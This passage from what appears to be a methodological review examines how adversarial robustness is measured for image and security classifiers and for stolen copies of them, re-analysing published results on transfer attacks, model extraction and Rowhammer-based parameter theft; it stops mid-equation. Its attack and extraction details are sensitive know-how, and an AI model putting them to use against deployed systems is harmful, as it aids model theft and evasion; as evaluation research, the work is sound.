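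Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured both average and worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1. A network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 71.0% accuracy under them, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more damaging norm for each image. Its mean accuracy over the two norms was 44.9%, which is not close to the accuracy in either case. Training on the more damaging of the two perturbations for each image raised worst-case accuracy to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that would have been possible if one network could match the networks trained against each norm separately.

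They also proved that such a trade-off can be unavoidable in an artificial two-class problem. In this problem, one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features each give a slight hint of it. A small L-infinity change can overturn all the weak features at once but cannot flip the strong one. An L1 change of size 2 can flip the strong feature but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and its error, averaged over the two kinds of change, is at least 50%, no better than guessing. Real images may not behave this way, but the losses on CIFAR-10 also suggest a trade-off.

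Testing other norms can also expose masked gradients. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 learned to ignore pixel values below about that level. An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels past this threshold, but the gradient below it is zero and so does not indicate that doing this would help. A network trained against all three norms looked robust to L1 and L2 changes under gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% once Tramèr and Boneh added gradient-free attacks.

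Accuracy under the worst case over several norms is called union accuracy. It can never exceed the accuracy under any single norm, as *S2O* (2026) notes. It also depends on the limit chosen for each norm, and *S2O* reports it for two sets of limits, one with 2/255 for L-infinity and the other with 8/255. Reported union accuracies remain low, with *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reaching 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class version of ImageNet. These results are two to four points above those of the methods it was compared with.

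Dai and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, with nine types of change, including colour shifts and spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. The 16 defended models they tested showed progress on average, but in the worst case every one did worse than random guessing. They took the worst case to be the attack that did the most damage over the whole test set, so accuracy could not have been higher if they had chosen the worst attack for each image.

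Even union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tried mixtures, such as a smaller rotation combined with smaller pixel changes. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 65.7% in the worst case over the two separate attacks to 56.0% under the mixture. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly notes that when PGD is run separately for each norm, each run explores only that norm's ball. The paper merges the separate PGD attacks into one.

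The choice between mean and worst case can reverse a ranking here too. Scionis and colleagues give AutoAttack results for two CIFAR-10 networks, listed under the names Wang and Maini:

| Network | Trained against | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | L-infinity | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 11.3% |
| Maini | all three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 45.2% | 35.5% |

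Which of the two is better depends on what an attacker is allowed to do. If the owner trained the victim only against L-infinity changes, its L1 accuracy measures robustness that the owner never tried to provide. Averaging across norms would then obscure whether the copy has kept the victim's L-infinity robustness, which is the comparison of interest.

### Accuracy as a curve

The other thing to combine is results at different values of ε. For each image, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong, with $d_i = 0$ if the model is wrong already. Robust accuracy at any ε is then

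$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d_i > \epsilon].$$

The curve starts at or just below clean accuracy, drops each time ε reaches some image's $d_i$, and can't rise. Real attacks overestimate $d_i$, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful change, so one run gives the whole curve. PGD works at a fixed ε, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each image. An evaluator who has only run PGD at a list of values can still count an error found at 4/255 as an error at 8/255, even if the attack missed it there, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. This takes the per-image worst case over ε instead of over attacks. It also hides any rise in accuracy as ε grows, which is a warning sign, so it helps to check the raw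 curve first.

Under a direct attack, the accuracy curve should reach zero as ε grows, because a large enough ε lets the attacker replace the picture with one from another class. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats accuracy that stays above zero as a likely sign of a failing attack. The curve for a transferred attack can level off well above zero, because pictures made to fool one model may not fool another.

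At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every test image into the same mid-grey square. The model gives that square a single label, which is right for only one class, so robust accuracy is at most 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. A reported robust accuracy of 30% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 would prove that the attack was weak.

Some papers give ε as a fraction of 1 and others in steps of 1/255:

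| ε | In steps of 1/255 | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | About a third of the usual CIFAR-10 limit |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | Roughly the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 |
| 0.2 | 51 | Most CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | The usual limit for MNIST |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | Any image can become uniform grey |

The 2022 comparison by Khaled and colleagues used perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.3, which covers most of this table. The units can also be misleading because many networks receive standardised inputs, where the mean has been subtracted from each value and the result divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an ε of 0.03 applied after standardisation is only 0.0075 on the original scale, or about 2/255.

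### When two curves cross

The accuracy curves of two models can cross, and then neither model is more robust at every ε. The curves of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one nearly always cross. The ordinary network starts ahead because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy somewhat. But when Tramèr and Boneh tested both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary one had 0.0% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and the adversarially trained one had 71.0%. A copy that has lost its victim's robustness could easily show the same pattern, so a test at a very small ε might favour the copy.

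The order of two robust networks can also reverse as ε grows. Under L2, Scionis and colleagues found that Wang's network leads Maini's by 12 points at the standard limit of 0.5 but falls behind at larger values. Over the full range of ε they tried, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. Reversals beyond the standard limit were much rarer under L-infinity, with only one, on ImageNet.

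It is tempting to avoid the choice of ε by using the area under the curve. Divided by the width of the range, this is just the average accuracy over that range:

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon.$$

Averaging accuracy over perturbation sizes still requires choosing an upper limit, $\epsilon_{\max}$, and this choice can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose a victim keeps 50% accuracy up to 8/255 and has none beyond it, while a copy keeps 20% up to 0.3. With $\epsilon_{\max}$ = 8/255, the victim averages 50% and the copy 20%. Raising $\epsilon_{\max}$ to 0.3 lowers the victim's average to about 5%, so the copy ranks higher, almost entirely because of values of ε at which a colour photograph would be ruined.

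Scionis and colleagues use a more careful version. They divide each network's area by that of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best network in their collection for that image. On this index, Maini's network scores 60.4 under L2 and Wang's scores 59.5, although the two differ by 12 points at the standard limit. They acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a model is strong, and they advise looking at the relevant part of the curve when choosing between models.

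### A PGD attack that stopped short

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) used an area summary of this kind on two small networks, one that detects phishing websites from 30 numerical features and one that detects network intrusions from 42. They ran FGSM and PGD on standardised features at ten evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.3, and called the average accuracy over this range the Robustness Index.

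Their PGD curves lie above their FGSM curves, so PGD did less damage even though it ought to be the stronger attack. They describe the difference as slight, but it is large for the phishing network. At ε = 0.3, that network's accuracy fell from 0.91 on clean inputs to 0.30 under FGSM and about 0.72 under PGD.

The PGD settings explain most of this. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so starting from the original input it could change a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM changed every feature by the full ε. Six of the ten ε values were larger than 0.1. Unless PGD used a random start, which the paper does not mention, it could not use the full ε at those six values and ran the same attack each time.

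The reported index fits this reading. If accuracy under PGD fell in a straight line from 0.91 to 0.72 between ε = 0 and 0.1 and then stayed flat, the average would be

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{0.91 + 0.72}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.72 \approx 0.75,$$

and the reported figure is 0.756. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.72 for the same model.) A steady fall over the whole range would have given about 0.82.

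Rajhans and Khawarey instead suggest that repeated projection back into the ball keeps PGD's changes small when the features are standardised, but this can't be right for the larger values of ε. Projection acts only on points that have left the ball, and PGD, which can move at most 0.1 here, never leaves a ball of radius 0.3. The FGSM image also lies inside the same ball, so projection would not stop PGD from reaching it. Ten steps would have to be at least 0.03 each to reach the edge at ε = 0.3.

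At ε = 0.3, the phishing network's accuracy is 0.30 under FGSM and 0.72 under PGD. The difference is evidence about the attacks rather than the classifiers. The FGSM result already shows that the network's robust accuracy is at most 0.30, and the PGD result doesn't lower that bound. Averaging the two would give 0.51, while counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks would give 0.30 or lower.

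The index also fails for the intrusion detector after adversarial training. The detector's clean accuracy was 0.73, but its reported index was 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. An accuracy curve that starts at 0.73 and never rises cannot average more than 0.73, so either the attacks made the inputs easier to classify over much of the range of perturbation sizes, or the figures contain a mistake. Readers could probably tell which from the ten accuracies used to compute the index, but not from the index alone.

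## On which model should the adversarial examples be made?

FGSM and PGD both need a model's gradients, and anyone comparing a victim with its copy has at least two models to take them from. Write $A_{s \to t}$ for the accuracy of model $t$ on adversarial examples made on model $s$. With the victim as $V$, the copy as $C$ and some outside network as $T$, the possible results form a grid:

| Examples made on | Tested on the victim | Tested on the copy |
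|---|---|---|
| Victim | $A_{V \to V}$ (direct) | $A_{V \to C}$ (transferred) |
| Copy | $A_{C \to V}$ (transferred) | $A_{C \to C}$ (direct) |
| Third model | $A_{T \to V}$ (transferred) | $A_{T \to C}$ (transferred) |

Only the two cells on the diagonal show direct attacks, which search for errors in the same model they are tested on. These cells therefore estimate each model's own robustness, and the comparison between them is the one that matters to a thief.

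Many evaluators would more naturally compare two cells in the same row. They make one set of examples, on the victim or on a third model, and test it on both the victim and the stolen model. This measures how well that set transfers.

The cell $A_{C \to V}$ measures how useful the copy is for attacking the victim, which is what an attacker who copied the model for that purpose wants to know. The copy only supplies the gradients, so this cell doesn't test the copy's own robustness.

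The diagonal cell should also be the lowest in its column. If it isn't, the direct attack has missed errors.

### Why a shared set of examples favours the copy

Testing both models on the same adversarial examples is somewhat unfair if the examples were made on only one of them. PGD on the victim searches the ball around each input for a point that the victim gets wrong. The copy may have plenty of errors in the same ball, but this search does not target them.

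Suppose a picture has two pixels, both at 0.6, and the correct label is "light". The victim uses only the first pixel and labels the picture light if that pixel is above 0.5. The copy applies the same rule to the second pixel. With ε = 0.15, FGSM on the victim changes the picture to (0.45, 0.6), which only the victim misclassifies, while FGSM on the copy gives (0.6, 0.45), which only the copy misclassifies. Neither model is robust on this picture, but testing the copy on the example made from the victim makes it look robust.

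In other words, examples made on the victim usually leave much more slack in the copy's score than in the victim's.

The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues suggests the size of this bias. It was about 14 points more accurate on adversarial examples made on a second network, trained in the same way, than under direct attack. The two networks should be about equally robust, but if an evaluator called one the victim and the other the copy, and tested both on the victim's examples, the copy would probably score about 14 points higher.

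Making the examples on a third model removes the built-in advantage, but the result then depends on which of the two models resembles it more. If a hardened victim had an ordinary copy, examples from an ordinary third model would barely lower the victim's accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues found for their network, but could lower the copy's a lot, which would bias the comparison against the copy.

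A low score on a shared set of adversarial examples proves that the copy has errors within ε, but a high score could mean either that the copy is robust or that the examples are poorly suited to attacking it.

In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues filled in grids of this kind with PGD-100 for four adversarially trained victims on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. The copies' accuracy on examples made on the victim was close to the victim's. When examples were made on one copy and tested on copies with other architectures, the effects were also similar. They called the combination "transferability stabilization" and took it as a sign that the copies had class boundaries like the victim's.

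That is a reasonable use of transferred examples, but the victim's row does not show that the two models are equally robust. When PGD-100 was run directly on each model, one of the CIFAR-10 victims kept 51.42% accuracy and its copy kept 29.68%, a gap of almost 22 points. Even within the row, the models are less equal than they look, because the copy's clean accuracy was 71.24%, against the victim's 82.92%. If the copy kept about 51% on the victim's examples, its accuracy fell by some 20 points, while the victim's fell by 31.5.

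### From the copy to a hardened victim

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* reports transfer in the other direction, from several copies to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 victim. Its success rate is the drop in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points. Direct FGSM at ε = 8/255 lowered the victim's accuracy from 82.57% on clean images to 56.99%, which gives the reported success rate of 25.58.

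Other papers define success differently. The same result would be 31.0% if only the images that the victim originally classified correctly were counted, and 43.0% if success were the percentage of all altered images that the victim misclassifies. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without the victim's clean accuracy.

The figures below are for ε = 8/255, and the PGD-20 lead is calculated from the other two columns. DFHL-RS, the paper's own extraction method, is designed to copy robustness, while the other three methods are designed only for accuracy.

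| Examples made on | FGSM | PGD-20 | Lead of PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 25.58 | 31.25 | +5.67 |
| A separate adversarially trained network | 21.44 | 24.33 | +2.89 |
| DFHL-RS copy | 22.77 | 24.59 | +1.82 |
| DFMS-HL copy | 13.95 | 14.52 | +0.57 |
| DFME copy | 9.25 | 9.06 | −0.19 |
| MAZE copy | 10.51 | 10.13 | −0.38 |

Transfer narrows the difference between the attacks. PGD-20 lowers the victim's accuracy by 5.67 points more than FGSM when both use the victim's gradients, but by only 1.82 points more when both use the DFHL-RS copy's gradients. With the DFME and MAZE copies, FGSM is slightly stronger, although differences of 0.2 or 0.4 points could easily be chance. An evaluator who saw only transferred results might conclude that the choice of attack hardly matters for this victim.

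PGD-20's lead also narrows at other values of ε. Under direct attack, it is 1.05 points at 4/255 and 12.03 points at 12/255. With examples made on the DFHL-RS copy, it is 0.25 and 4.95 points, respectively.

The paper notes that the gap between transferred and direct attacks shrinks as ε decreases. For PGD-20, it falls from 9.77 percentage points at 12/255 to 3.00 at 4/255. This is expected, because every attack does less damage at a small ε. Relative to the direct attack's damage, the transferred attack barely changes: PGD-20 from the copy does 80% as much damage at 12/255, 79% at 8/255 and 78% at 4/255. For FGSM, the proportion falls from 93% to 82%.

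The reported success rate of 71.73 for PGD-20 from the MAZE copy at 12/255 is almost certainly a misprint. It would leave the victim with 10.84% accuracy, about the level of guessing, whereas direct PGD-20 at the same ε lowers its accuracy by only 49.02 points. A transferred attack can beat a direct one that has failed, but the MAZE copy was among the weakest sources in every other test, and FGSM from it scored only 17.42 at 12/255. The intended figure was probably 17.73, with the first two digits swapped. Using 71.73 instead raises MAZE's mean over the six tests from 10.7 to 19.7, which puts it ahead of DFMS-HL at 14.4.

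These results also show that making the examples on the copy biases the comparison in the victim's favor. PGD-20 examples made on the DFHL-RS copy at 8/255 leave the victim with 57.98% accuracy and the copy with 40.07%, a gap of 18 points. When each model is attacked directly, the victim's accuracy is 51.31% and the gap is only 11 points. The paper doesn't report the copy's accuracy on examples made on the victim.

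### How much of the transfer comes from copying?

An attacker doesn't necessarily need a stolen model to craft adversarial examples that fool the victim. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks that merely learned the same task, so a test of attacks crafted on a stolen copy needs a control network trained without the victim's answers.

In the table above, the separate adversarially trained network is such a control, and it does nearly as well as the best copy. With PGD-20 at 8/255, examples made on the control lower the victim's accuracy by 24.33 points, against 24.59 for those made on the DFHL-RS copy, which took about 38 million queries to make. At 12/255 the control is ahead by 1.19 points. However, the control was trained on the victim's own training data, while the copier had no natural images. Matching the control is therefore a real achievement for someone without that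 data, but someone who has it gains very little from stealing the model.

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) got a very different result in *DeepSteal*. Instead of querying the victim, they ran a program on the same computer and used Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Whether a cell flips depends on the bits stored next to it, so the pattern of flips reveals part of the victim's parameters. They used the recovered bits to constrain a new network, and trained it on about 8% of the original training data. Their model is stolen in a broader sense than others in this literature, and is much more closely linked to the victim's parameters.

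Rakin and colleagues report the copy's accuracy and fidelity along with an "accuracy under attack", which is the *victim's* accuracy on examples made on the copy, $A_{C \to V}$, using PGD-7 at ε = 0.031. A low value therefore means that the copy is useful for attacking the victim, not that the copy itself is fragile.

These are their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a common image network, after different numbers of rounds of reading memory. They used all the recovered bits in each case:

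| Source of the examples | Source's clean accuracy | Agreement with victim | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, no stolen bits | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Copy after 1,500 rounds | 75.90% | 77.13% | 54.49% |
| Copy after 3,000 rounds | 86.28% | 87.54% | 5.69% |
| Copy after 4,000 rounds | 89.15% | 90.64% | 1.89% |
| Victim itself | 93.16% | 100% | 0.00% |

Adversarial examples made on the control, which was trained on the same 8% of the data, already lower the victim's accuracy by 30.6 points. Examples made on the copy after 4,000 rounds lower it by 91.3 points, so most of the damage here comes from the theft.

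Agreement between the copy and the victim is a poor guide to how well the attack transfers. Between 1,500 and 3,000 rounds, agreement rises by about ten points, while the victim's accuracy under the transferred attack falls by 49. The copy of a victim with a different architecture, VGG-11, had 86.55% agreement after 4,000 rounds, only a point less than the ResNet-18 copy after 3,000. But the VGG-11 victim kept 17.2% accuracy under the transferred attack, three times as much as the other victim.

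If agreement on ordinary images predicts transfer so badly, an attacker who wants a copy for making adversarial examples might do better to choose the queries with transfer in mind. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) do roughly this in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*. They start from random noise, get soft labels from the victim, keep the inputs with the lowest top-class probability, and make slightly altered versions of those for the next round. The queries gradually collect along the borders between classes.

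Across three datasets, adversarial examples made on their copies fooled the victim 82% of the time on average, compared with 60% for copies made by the next-best extraction method. The gain was largest on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), where success rose from 44% to 88%. Success rose from 50% to 69% on photographs of monkeys, but only from 87% to 90% on CIFAR-10.

The victims had ordinary training, and the attack was ten-step PGD at ε = 30/255, nearly four times the usual limit for colour photographs. Success rates this high would be very surprising against a hardened victim at 8/255. The comparison also covers only extraction methods and has no independently trained network as a control, so it is unclear how much of the 90% success rate on CIFAR-10 depended on using a stolen copy.

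Biton Dor and Mirsky treat transfer success as a measure of the copy's fidelity, reasoning that examples transfer well when the two models' boundaries and gradients line up. Their results suggest that it measures something narrower. On Fashion-MNIST, they replaced half the border queries with inputs on which the victim was confident. The copy's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.2%, but transfer success rose from 87.6% to 90.7%. They suggest this is because PGD starts from an ordinary picture and needs good gradients on the way to the border. The same mixture lowered both figures on the monkey photographs, so it doesn't always improve transfer.

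### When FGSM transfers better than PGD

PGD is normally the stronger direct attack, but *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGSM lowered a malware detector's accuracy more than PGD did at all eight values of ε tested. At ε = 0.15, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 47.1% under FGSM and to 56.3% under PGD.

All of these examples were transferred. The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees that compare a program's features with fixed thresholds. Its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so FGSM and PGD can't attack it directly. Alevcan and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the forest's labels and made the examples on that copy. Their result belongs in the $A_{C \to V}$ cell and is not evidence that FGSM is the stronger attack on a model whose gradients it can use.

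How could the cruder attack transfer better? If the victim does have gradients, a small change $\delta$ raises its loss by roughly

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the victim's gradient for feature $i$. FGSM on the copy sets every $\delta_i$ to +ε or −ε according to the sign of the *copy's* gradient. Each feature on which the two gradients have the same sign adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the victim's loss, and each feature on which they differ subtracts as much. What counts is how often the signs agree, weighted by how much the victim relies on each feature.

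PGD can do worse for two reasons. First, it moves toward points where the copy's loss is especially high, and some of these points have high loss only on the copy. Later steps may then follow signs that differ between the two models. Second, PGD can reverse direction on some features and leave them well inside the permitted range, which makes $\delta$ smaller. On a forest, a smaller change moves fewer features across a threshold.

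Alevcan and colleagues favour the first reason and say that PGD overfits the copy. They also report that PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller than FGSM's in L2, so the second reason needs ruling out. Their figures allow a rough check, because the L2 size of an FGSM change is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.15, PGD's changes were 0.775 times the size of FGSM's, or about the size of FGSM's at ε = 0.116. PGD fooled the detector on 43.7% of inputs at ε = 0.15, while FGSM fooled it on 45.4% at ε = 0.10, where its changes were smaller than PGD's. Size in L2 therefore doesn't explain the result alone.

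The evidence for overfitting is also weak. Overfitting requires PGD to do better than FGSM on the copy and worse on the forest. The paper gives a transfer score for each attack at each ε, defined as the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the copy. Dividing the forest's success rate by this score should recover the success rate on the copy, but the result is about 0.66 in all 16 cases. The success rate on the copy is very unlikely to have been the same for both attacks at every ε from 0.01 to 0.20, and the paper describes it as rising with ε. Presumably every score was calculated with the same fixed divisor, in which case the scores contain no information about how well either attack did on the copy.

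The experiment is also limited to a single pair of models, and the copy is rather poor, with 74.0% accuracy. The attacks altered 30 standardised features instead of the programs, so some of the altered feature lists may not correspond to any working program.

Still, the finding fits the pattern in the CIFAR-10 transfer results, where PGD-20 beat FGSM by nearly six points using the victim's own gradients but had no lead using those of the accuracy-only copies. A neural network and a forest are even less alike than that victim and its copies. For a scout, it makes sense to try both attacks and count an input as a success if either version works, since FGSM adds only one gradient computation to those PGD already needs.

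## Did the first comparison show that stolen models are as robust as their victims?

When Khaled and colleagues presented their comparison at a security conference in August 2022, they believed that nobody had yet studied the extraction of adversarially trained models. They concluded that adversarial training makes a victim easier to copy and that the copy is as robust as the victim.

### Victims, copies and test sets

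For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Khaled and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-34, an image network already trained on ImageNet. For MNIST, they used a small network with two convolutional blocks. They trained an ordinary victim on each dataset, then made hardened victims by running FGSM or PGD on the training images at one value of ε, adding the altered images to the training set, and training again with the same settings. They kept ε at or below 0.15 for this step so that the noise would not ruin the images.

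They copied each victim with the Knockoff Nets procedure of Orekondy and colleagues, using soft labels and up to 50,000 queries. They queried the CIFAR-10 and SVHN victims with ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the MNIST victims with pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. Each copy had a different architecture from its victim. Copies of the ResNet-34 victims used VGG-16, and copies of the MNIST victims used LeNet, an early digit-recognition network. All the queries were ordinary pictures, so no copy trained on an adversarial example.

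Finally, they tested victims and copies on images altered by FGSM and PGD at eight values of ε from 0.01 to 0.3. For each victim, they used the copy made with the most queries.

### Are hardened victims easier to copy?

The evidence for the first conclusion is clearest on SVHN, where the published figures are complete. The last three columns give the copy's accuracy on clean images, and its agreement with the victim was 0.3 to 0.7 points higher in every case.

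| Victim | ε in training | Victim's clean accuracy | Copy, 15,000 queries | Copy, 25,000 queries | Copy, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 96.14% | 57.17% | 71.65% | 84.29% |
| FGSM-trained | 0.03 | 96.33% | 59.36% | 72.08% | 85.69% |
| FGSM-trained | 0.05 | 96.54% | 61.07% | 76.34% | 86.46% |
| FGSM-trained | 0.10 | 96.41% | 62.91% | 78.12% | 86.36% |
| FGSM-trained | 0.15 | 96.37% | 61.48% | 75.52% | 84.07% |
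| PGD-trained | 0.03 | 96.53% | 59.36% | 72.08% | 84.57% |
| PGD-trained | 0.05 | 96.40% | 63.09% | 75.21% | 86.76% |
| PGD-trained | 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.39% | 76.26% | 85.72% |
| PGD-trained | 0.15 | 96.42% | 62.76% | 74.81% | 84.81% |

The copy of the hardened victim is more accurate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its average lead mostly disappears as the number of queries increases, falling from 4.8 points at 15,000 queries to 3.4 at 25,000 and 1.3 at 50,000.

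Khaled and colleagues put the gain at "up to ×1.2". The largest ratio in the SVHN results is 65.39 to 57.17, or 1.14, and at 50,000 queries the ratio is only 1.03. The higher figure comes from a box plot that also covers other settings. Their abstract reads as if a copier could get 1.2 times the accuracy from less than three quarters of the queries, but the SVHN figures don't show both at once. The best copy made with 25,000 queries has 78.12% accuracy, well below the 84.29% from 50,000 queries to the ordinary victim.

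The saving in queries is plausible on its own. If accuracy rose in a straight line between the ordinary victim's results at 15,000 and 25,000 queries, its copy would reach 65.39% at about 20,700 queries. The copy of the best hardened victim needed 15,000, or 72% as many. The true saving is probably a little smaller, since accuracy tends to rise fastest at first.

Two rows of the table almost certainly contain an error, either a copying mistake or one run reported twice. At ε = 0.03, the copies of the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained victims have identical accuracies at 15,000 and 25,000 queries, and identical agreement figures (59.73% and 72.62%). The victims are different networks with different clean accuracies, and their copies differ by more than a percentage point at 50,000 queries. The test set has about 26,000 images, so each of the four matches is to within three images. The first conclusion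 doesn't depend on these entries, because the gains at ε = 0.03 are the smallest at both query budgets, and leaving out either row would raise the average slightly.

A larger problem is that all 24 comparisons use the same three copies of one ordinary victim. If the copy made with 15,000 queries turned out badly by chance, all eight hardened victims would look easier to copy at that budget. The eight copies of hardened victims made with 50,000 queries differ by up to 2.7 points, about twice their average lead. A second ordinary victim and a few repeated runs would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

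The hardened victims also differ from the ordinary one in more than robustness. They trained on a larger set of images for the same maximum number of passes, so they probably received more updates. Perhaps any extra noisy data would have made them easier to copy. Training another victim on images with random noise of the same size would test this. The hardened victims may also have given less confident answers. If so, their soft labels would have contained more information about the rival classes for the copier to learn from.

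*A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses adversarial training as one of the four phases of a defence against copying. The two positions may be compatible, since this defence is aimed at copiers who send specially crafted queries, and Khaled and colleagues sent ordinary pictures. On the SVHN evidence, adversarial training seems to give a modest advantage to a copier with a small budget, at least when the queries are ordinary pictures and the answers are soft labels.

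### The case for inherited robustness

The second conclusion is better supported than one might expect. Khaled and colleagues found the same pattern on three datasets, with two attacks and a wide range of perturbation sizes. They wrote that the copies of hardened victims were "as robust as the target models". These copies also withstood attacks better than copies of ordinary victims did.

The best evidence comes from comparing the two groups of copies. On each dataset, both groups had the same architecture, source of queries and training settings. The only intended difference was the victim's answers, so if one group was really more robust, something in those answers must have caused this.

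A hardened victim could pass some of its robustness to a copy. Its probabilities should change less when the picture changes slightly, so a copy trained on 50,000 of its soft labels might learn a smoother function than one trained on an ordinary victim's answers, even without seeing an altered image.

Higher clean accuracy cannot explain the better results of copies of hardened victims either. On SVHN, these copies were on average only 1.3 points more accurate on clean images at 50,000 queries.

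Khaled and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that adversarial examples "crafted to evade the classification of the victim" are less effective against the copy because the copier's images come from outside the victim's training distribution.

This explanation undermines the paper's conclusion, because if a copy resists the adversarial examples by differing from its victim, it didn't inherit that resistance. The explanation also applies equally to copies of ordinary victims, which were trained on the same outside images, so it can't explain why the other copies did better.

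They also compare extraction to defensive distillation, in which an owner trains a second network on the soft labels of a first to make the second one robust. During training, the owner divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, which makes the probabilities softer. This precedent doesn't help their argument, because Carlini and Wagner had already shown in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that better attacks find adversarial examples for distilled networks as reliably as for ordinary ones. The older attacks failed because removing the temperature after training left the distilled networks with very large logits, which saturated the usual loss.

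### Whose gradients produced the test images?

The phrase about evading the victim suggests that Khaled and colleagues made the test images on a victim and reused them on the copies. They also write of testing all the models on "several sets of adversarial examples", which sounds like sets prepared in advance. But they never state which network supplied the gradients. There are three possibilities:

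| Examples made on | Ordinary victim | Its copy | Hardened victim | Its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary victim, for all tests | direct | transferred | transferred | transferred |
| The victim in each pair | direct | transferred | direct | transferred |
| Each model under test | direct | direct | direct | direct |

Generating new adversarial examples on each model would be the right test of robustness, but it fits badly with the explanation that the copy resists the examples because they target the victim. Examples generated on the copy would target the copy.

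It also fits the results badly. Khaled and colleagues report that ordinary victims were the most vulnerable models and that extracted models were more robust, apparently including copies of ordinary victims. An ordinary network has almost no accuracy left under a competent direct attack at the usual perturbation limits for colour photographs, and a copy trained in the ordinary way on an ordinary victim's outputs should be just as fragile. If the copies did clearly better, they were probably tested on adversarial examples made for another model.

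Testing every model on adversarial examples made against the ordinary victim would produce the whole reported pattern. The ordinary victim would score lowest because it is the only model attacked directly. Its copy would do better because the examples have to transfer to it, and the hardened victims and their copies would do better still because they resemble the ordinary victim less. Jagielski and colleagues note that adversarial examples transfer more easily between more similar models. When they recovered a network's parameters almost exactly, examples made on the copy fooled the victim every time.

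In that case, even the attacks' greater success against copies of ordinary victims is little evidence of how robust the copies are. A copy of the ordinary victim has learned similar class boundaries, so adversarial examples made against that victim should fool it most often. The copy of a hardened victim has learned different boundaries. Both copies could have zero robust accuracy and still get very different scores on this test.

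If the adversarial examples used to test each copy were made on its victim, the hardened victims at least faced a direct attack. Their copies had an easier test because the examples were made on another model, and the difference in architecture would have made it even easier. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports that examples made on EfficientNet, MobileNet and AlexNet copies transferred poorly to a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10, even though the copies had high accuracy and agreement. Transfer from victim to copy can differ, but Khaled and colleagues paired ResNet-34 victims with VGG-16 copies, so their examples probably transferred poorly too.

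The SVHN figures give another reason to suspect that the test used transferred examples. The copies made with 50,000 queries have clean accuracies about 10 to 12 points below those of their hardened victims, so a copy can match its victim under attack only if the attack lowers its accuracy by about 10 points less. If both score 60%, the victim is still right on 62% of the images it originally classified correctly, while a copy with a clean accuracy of 86% is still right on 70% of its own. It is strange for a copy to lose less accuracy than its victim, even though it might inherit some of the victim's robustness. The result is much less strange if the test images were made to fool the victim.

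This is an inference from the paper's wording and pattern of results, because the paper doesn't specify the source of the examples. Khaled and colleagues released their code, and running FGSM and PGD afresh on each copy would settle whether the copies are as robust as their victims, whichever set of examples they originally used.

### Were the hardened victims robust?

If a victim model is not robust, a stolen copy can match its robustness without being robust itself. This is a real possibility here because of how Khaled and colleagues trained their hardened victims.

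Khaled and colleagues describe making adversarial examples from the training set and then adding them to it, whereas standard adversarial training makes new ones at every step. If they added one altered version of each image, the hardened victim minimised

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)\right],$$

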